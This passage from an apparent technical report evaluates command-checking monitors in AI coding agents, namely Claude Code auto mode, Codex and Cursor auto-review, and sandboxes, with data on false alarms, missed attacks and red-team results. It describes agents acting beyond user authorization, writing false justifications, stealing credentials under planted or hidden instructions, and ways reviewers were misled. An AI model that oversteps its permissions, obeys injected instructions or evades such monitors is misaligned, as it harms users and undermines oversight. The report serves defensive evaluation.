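Official installers alone could cause most of the false alarms. Suppose a rule caught every attack, and its only false alarms were steps resembling Claude 4 Sonnet's unchecked downloads, at a rate of one step in 800. If one command in 10,000 were an attack, about 7% of the rule's alarms would be for real attacks.

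### Choosing a threshold

A developer can make a checker stricter or more lenient by changing its threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues tried six thresholds on the version of CARE that uses only fixed rules, counting every warning as a block. The last two columns of the table apply their results to 10,000 commands, 1% of them dangerous.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmless commands blocked | Real alarms |
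|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.82% | 26.14% | 2,588 | 3.6% |
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% | 2,287 | 4.1% |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% | 180 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% | 180 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 48.18% | 1.82% | 180 | 21% |
| 0.30 | 35.91% | 1.52% | 150 | 19% |

CARE's threshold is best set at 0.10 or 0.15. Raising it above 0.15 makes CARE miss many more attacks while blocking almost as many harmless commands. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 blocks more harmless commands without catching more attacks.

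The scoring formula probably explains the large jump between the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.10. An otherwise unsuspicious download scores 0.12. A program missing from CARE's list gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the total. CARE allows both at 0.15, but at 0.10 it blocks every download and every unlisted program.

In the 10,000-command example, the stricter setting catches 21 more dangerous commands and blocks about 2,100 more harmless ones, or 100 for each additional catch. If each unnecessary block wastes a minute, the stricter setting is worthwhile when the average attack does more harm than losing 100 minutes, as stolen passwords easily could. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 170 hours, which makes the stricter setting harder to justify.

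### What false alarms cost an agent

Liu and colleagues also measured how much each checker interfered with legitimate work, using 300 harmless tasks from NL2SH-ALFA, a collection that pairs requests in English with shell commands. One task is to count the different browsers and other programs that contacted a web server in the past hour. The agent had one attempt at each task in the first version of the test. The second version allowed up to five turns, so the agent could try something else after a block.

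| Checker | Solved, one attempt | Blocks | Solved, five turns | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.33% | 0 | 65.33% | 0 |
| CARE | 57.00% | 1 | 65.33% | 4 |
| CARE, rules only | 55.67% | 7 | 64.33% | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.67% | 10 | 62.33% | 45 |
| Qwen with the threat list | 50.00% | 44 | 57.67% | 176 |
| Granite Guardian | 36.67% | 131 | 49.33% | 529 |

With five turns, the agent solved as many tasks under CARE as it did with no checker. Granite Guardian kept it from solving 48 of the 196 tasks it could otherwise solve. The extra turns narrowed the gap between Granite Guardian and no checker from about 21 percentage points to 16. But Granite Guardian blocked many of the new attempts, and the average task took 2.86 turns instead of 1.69.

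These tasks were short, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session. If a checker wrongly flags a share f of harmless commands and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless commands is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If errors were independent, CARE's false-alarm rate of 0.91% would mean about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless commands, and 60% in 100. At Granite Guardian's 45.9%, the chance would be 95% in just five commands. Real errors aren't independent, because an agent often repeats similar commands, so some sessions would have no false alarms while others would have the same one repeatedly.

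The test also provides little evidence about installers. Someone setting up a new computer could have several commands blocked in the first few minutes, even if the checker rarely interferes with later work.

### How false alarms affect security analysts

Security analysts have dealt with this problem for decades, many of them in security operations centers, which review alerts from an organization's detection software. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million alerts that one center received over four years. According to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, the center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were true attacks. By that standard, a checker whose alarms were real 0.8% of the time would be unusually good. But reviewing alerts is part of an analyst's job, whereas each alert interrupts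 a developer's work.

Another 49% of the alerts at that center correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributes most false positives to such "benign triggers", based on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. An alert about Rust's installer would be one, because the command does download and run code. To avoid the alert, the checker would have to determine whether the user wanted Rust and whether the address belonged to the Rust project, because a more accurate rule for recognizing downloads would still match the command.

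Frequent false alarms also make people worse at noticing real ones. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research showing that human operators perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, and notes that intrusion detectors often have false alarm rates above 95%. Few experiments had measured this effect on security analysts, so its size for them was uncertain.

Analysts can still be fairly accurate. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, twelve employees of a security operations center reviewed real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly separated real problems from false alarms in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small, so the percentage is rough.

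The missing reasons become a problem when a team turns such decisions into exclusions in its detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* traced nine years of changes to the public Sigma rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. A maintainer can add an exclusion in a minute to silence an annoying alarm, but to remove it safely, they have to find out why it was added and whether the reason still applies.

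Exclusions can also be much broader than their writers intended. A program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those based on a file's location or name just by choosing a suitable name. Exclusions for installers carry a similar risk. Homebrew's script is on GitHub, where anyone can publish files. An exclusion for the whole site would also cover other people's scripts, so it should name the script's exact address instead.

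### Responding to an alarm

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting before acting on a signal. That might suit an intruder who sets off several alarms over time, but one download-and-execute command can steal a user's passwords within seconds, so a checker has to decide before the command runs.

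Blocking gives the strongest protection, and how much it disrupts users depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. A warning that lets the command run causes little disruption when the alarm is false. But if the alarm is real, the user may read the warning after the malware has already started, so warnings are a poor fit for download-and-execute commands.

The checker can instead hold the command and ask the user. Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for commands that fetch content from the web, and the user can approve a command once or add a rule that always allows it. The user often knows whether the installation makes sense. But people become less careful with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking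 therefore works best when the checker does it rarely.

A block can also be less disruptive if the assistant learns the reason and finds another way. Many tools can be installed more safely than by running a script straight from the internet. Anthropic also distributes Claude Code through Homebrew, WinGet (a package manager for Windows) and signed Linux repositories. Homebrew requires human review of packages in its main collections, and its sample entries include a hash of the file to download. Astral suggests that users can read its installation script before running it, but this helps only if they then run the same script.

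The alternative isn't always safer. An assistant might split the download and the execution into two commands, which CARE could let through. If a hostile web page prompted the installation, installing the same program another way is no safer. A package manager also has to be installed before it can be used, although Homebrew offers a conventional Mac installer as an alternative to its script.

Claude Code's automatic mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user about further actions. A checker with CARE's false-positive rate would reach 20 false blocks after about 2,200 harmless commands, while one with Granite Guardian's rate would reach 20 after about 44. Three blocks in a row could come much sooner, because an assistant that retries a blocked installation will often write a similar command.

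More context can prevent some of these alarms. Claude Code's checker accepts a user's approval for many blocked actions if the user names both the action and what makes it dangerous. By default, it also lets the assistant install packages that the project's files list as dependencies. This spares developers many interruptions but requires them to trust whoever wrote the list.

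## How do command checks perform in products people use?

Three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, now use a model to decide whether risky actions may run. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests, these checks stop most dangerous actions and interrupt users far less than permission prompts do. Claude Code's check did much worse in outside tests on harder tasks. None of the three companies has published a detection rate for encoded download-and-execute commands.

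### Which actions Claude Code checks

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November, with a few exceptions such as sessions that developers launch from a script.

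Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the developer can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web fetches and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

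Users can also write rules that let certain commands skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let almost any code run unchecked. A download-and-execute command is a shell command, so it normally reaches the classifier.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, not by how its text looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents. But if the agent downloads a script and runs it later, the classifier never receives the contents, because they come from a server. It has to decide from the address, the user's request and a default rule against running code from untrusted sources.

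### A fast filter and a slower review

The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt outputs a single token that allows or flags the action. If it flags the action, the second stage processes the same input again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning. The second stage can also reuse most of the first stage's computation.

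Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's written explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent might write a persuasive but false justification, such as that the user had already approved the action. It removes the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. The classifier therefore avoids this weakness of self-checks.

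The disadvantage is that the classifier cannot determine where the agent found a name or an address. If a user asks the agent to follow a project's setup guide, the classifier receives the request and the resulting command but not the guide, so it cannot check whether the command matches the guide.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When it included the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user authorized. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

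A separate probe scans tool results before the agent processes them and adds a warning to any that look like prompt injection. Planted instructions succeed only if they get past this probe, steer the agent and produce a command that the classifier accepts as both safe and consistent with the user's request.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The table compares the first stage alone with the complete system.

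| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives. But it can only overturn blocks, so every dangerous action it wrongly allows is a new miss. It roughly tripled the miss rate on the data leaks.

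If dangerous commands are rare, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than real ones. But the agent receives the reason for each block and can usually continue without interrupting the user.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate on similar actions could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

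In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same error could happen with installers, because a developer who asks for a working test environment has not necessarily agreed to let the agent install every program in a web page's instructions.

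Of the three sets, the data leaks are the most similar to encoded commands, because many of them used obfuscation. But they sent data out rather than downloading and running a program, and Anthropic does not report the obfuscated cases separately.

### How well do people do?

Without auto mode, a person has to approve or reject these actions. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% in its March article. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do object to some proposals when they examine them.

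Anthropic attributes part of the difference to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them. Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, then recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

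By Anthropic's counts, the testers blocked 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, so a tired reviewer adds very little to the classifier. Auto mode's detection rate stayed the same throughout a session, while the testers' rate fell.

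The study's testers were working on someone else's code with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on their own projects. The planted commands may have had little to do with the task, which would make them easier to catch for a classifier that compares each command with the user's request. In its article, Anthropic does not list the commands or say whether any were encoded, and a classifier that catches 89% of clearly dangerous commands could do worse on subtle ones. Still, developers on their own projects would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match auto mode.

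Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Also, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

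### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks trying to get attacks past auto mode. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic some that worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic also added rules on which data the agent may share and where.

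Apollo then retested the classifier, partly with attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all attacks, shared and withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the withheld attacks is better evidence of a general improvement, because Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to fit them. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Most of the changes Anthropic describes concern repositories and data leaks, so they may do little to help the classifier recognize a hidden download.

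Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates, but it describes a trade-off in when a monitor should block a risky change. Blocking the change when it first appears stops some work that would never have caused harm, while waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to intervene. The same trade-off applies when an agent downloads a program in one command and runs it in another, because a checker can either block the download or wait for the second command.

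After these changes, an outside researcher, Rehberger, still got past auto mode in three or four of five runs in August 2026, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are too few to estimate a general success rate.

### Outside tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests for simulated system administration, such as canceling old jobs on a shared computer. The requests varied in how precisely they identified the target, and fixed rules determined which items the user had authorized the agent to change.

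The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%). Fifty-one of those 115 were edits to files inside the project folder, which never go to the classifier. The classifier evaluated the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it evaluated (31.9%).

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put authorized and forbidden items side by side, often with nearly identical names, so the classifier had to work out exactly what the user had permitted. Anthropic had found the same difficulty in its own misses. The test did not include attacks. The unchecked file edits matter less for a download-and-execute command, which normally needs the shell.

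*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often harm occurred in 682 tasks where a reasonable request could lead an agent to leak a password, delete data or weaken a security setting. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. In another 102 tasks, the harmful behavior was inside a program that the command started, and the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. The difference in this smaller set is only nine tasks, so it could be due to chance.

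These results apply to auto mode's design more than to the product, because the researchers replaced its classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, not a Claude model. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, which could account for part of the difference.

In the 102 tasks, as with a download, the command's text does not reveal what the program will do. For each dangerous task, the researchers made a harmless version with the same request and command, so a checker that received only the text could not distinguish the two.

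Wu and colleagues built a checker called Caper that runs a command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command in a container without network access, and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then judges the command from a short report of these effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the saved copy.

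Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper, while keeping the same agent and judging model, reduced harm on the 102 tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions, while auto mode blocked 3.9%. In the researchers' own software, Caper's judging model took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about as long as it took without the report.

Caper would reveal less about a command that downloads and runs a program. Without a network the download fails, so the report shows the attempted connection but not what the program would have done. The attempted connection may be enough reason to block the command, but an official installer would attempt one too. Malware can also detect that it is in a test environment and behave harmlessly there. Neither of the researchers' benchmarks included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

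### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. If an action needs more access, Codex has to request it. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of a person.

A download-and-execute command needs the network, so under these settings it cannot work until the reviewer approves it, whether or not it is encoded.

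OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic, by contrast, withholds tool results from its command check. With those results, OpenAI's reviewer can check whether a command came from the setup guide the user mentioned, but it may also receive any instructions that someone planted in the guide.

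*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

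OpenAI measured safety on synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved stealing secrets, uploading data or running an attacker's code on the user's machine (remote code execution). The 99.3% figure is the most relevant result from the three products, because a malicious download-and-execute command is a form of remote code execution.

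Trębacz and colleagues do not report the number of cases or a rate for each category. If the three categories were equal in size and every miss involved remote code execution, the reviewer would still have caught about 98% of the remote code execution cases. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the overall catch rate dropped to 90.2%. They say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny, and that they often agreed with the reviewer.

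The reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI employees had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough estimate of its false-positive rate, because people sometimes approve dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

OpenAI warns against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. In its own tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the company does not expect to eliminate such failures. The reviewer evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model hiding its intentions could do damage inside the sandbox without review. Such a model could also make a harmful request look ordinary. Some users had also written rules that let every Python command run outside the sandbox without review.

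### Cursor's classifier

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, introduced a feature called Auto-review in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, commands on the user's list of permitted actions run immediately, others run in a sandbox where possible, and the rest go to a classifier.

This classifier can read files on the user's machine before it decides, including any local script that a command would run. This helps when an agent has downloaded a file and is about to run it, but the classifier cannot read a program that is still on a server. Cursor warns that the classifier can flag safe commands and miss dangerous ones.

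To test Auto-review, the company removed duplicates from about 12 hours of internal developer sessions and labeled 6,122 actions, Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. It added synthetic dangerous cases, such as reading secrets or following untrusted instructions. It also ran cases repeatedly, because a classifier that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions.

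In use, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions the classifier misses, so these figures indicate the feature's convenience but not its safety.

### Why the figures do not rank the products

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
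| What the model reviews | Shell commands, web fetches and most actions outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox | Actions that are neither permitted in advance nor sandboxed |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases | No figure |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of requests that people had approved | No figure |

Codex's 90.3% does not show that it is safer than Claude Code, because OpenAI generated its cases while Anthropic collected real ones, and the two sets may differ a lot in difficulty. The rates for harmless actions are not comparable either. OpenAI's rate covers only actions that needed to leave the sandbox, which are probably harder to judge than the average tool call.

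The companies chose these tests themselves and published the results for their own products. The figures may still be accurate, and Anthropic's 17% is unflattering, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests because the data is private. The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's March results came from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's April results came from GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both models now have successors.

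The published evidence on encoded download-and-execute commands is indirect. Anthropic's data-leak cases included obfuscation and OpenAI's injection cases included remote code execution, but neither company reports how its check handled commands that combined the two. These checks also apply only to actions an agent takes, so they would not have stopped the Mac users who pasted commands from shared ChatGPT and Claude conversations into a terminal.

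### What a sandbox adds

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that any model-based check will sometimes miss a dangerous command, so something else has to limit the damage. A sandbox can do this even when the classifier misjudges the command.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two kinds of restriction in Claude Code's sandbox. File isolation lets a command change files in the current folder but not outside it. Network isolation sends all traffic through a separate program that permits connections only to approved sites. The operating system enforces both on the command and on any programs it starts.

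If a classifier wrongly allows an encoded download-and-execute command, network isolation can still block the download. If the program arrives anyway, perhaps from an approved site, file isolation can keep it from altering the rest of the system, and network isolation can keep it from sending stolen passwords to an unapproved server. Both restrictions are necessary because a program with free access to files could disable the network limits, and one with free access to the network could send out anything it could read.

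Sandboxes also reduce approval fatigue, because an agent can work inside one without asking about every step. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. However, the sandbox is off by default in Claude Code, and it covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file and web tools.

Checking a command against the user's intent is not enough when the user has been tricked. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with hidden instructions to steal credentials, and Claude stole them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's instructions had no mismatch to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have worked. The same reasoning applies when a criminal persuades someone to ask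 an assistant to run a malicious installer.

Sandboxes also have gaps. In another case, planted instructions made Anthropic's Cowork agent send files out through a site that its network rules had to permit. Anthropic now assumes that approving a site gives access to everything the site offers, including any way to upload or download files. Cursor's default network rules permit many sites that developers use to get packages and tools, so those rules do not block every download. Anthropic also warns that a sandboxed program can still change the project's code if it has permission to write there.

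In Codex and Cursor, the reviewer decides which commands may leave the sandbox, so a download-and-execute command that it wrongly approves runs without the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's first version of Cowork avoided this by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, where no component had authority to let a command run outside. Anthropic later moved the agent out because a failure in the virtual machine made Cowork unusable, but the code the agent runs stayed inside.
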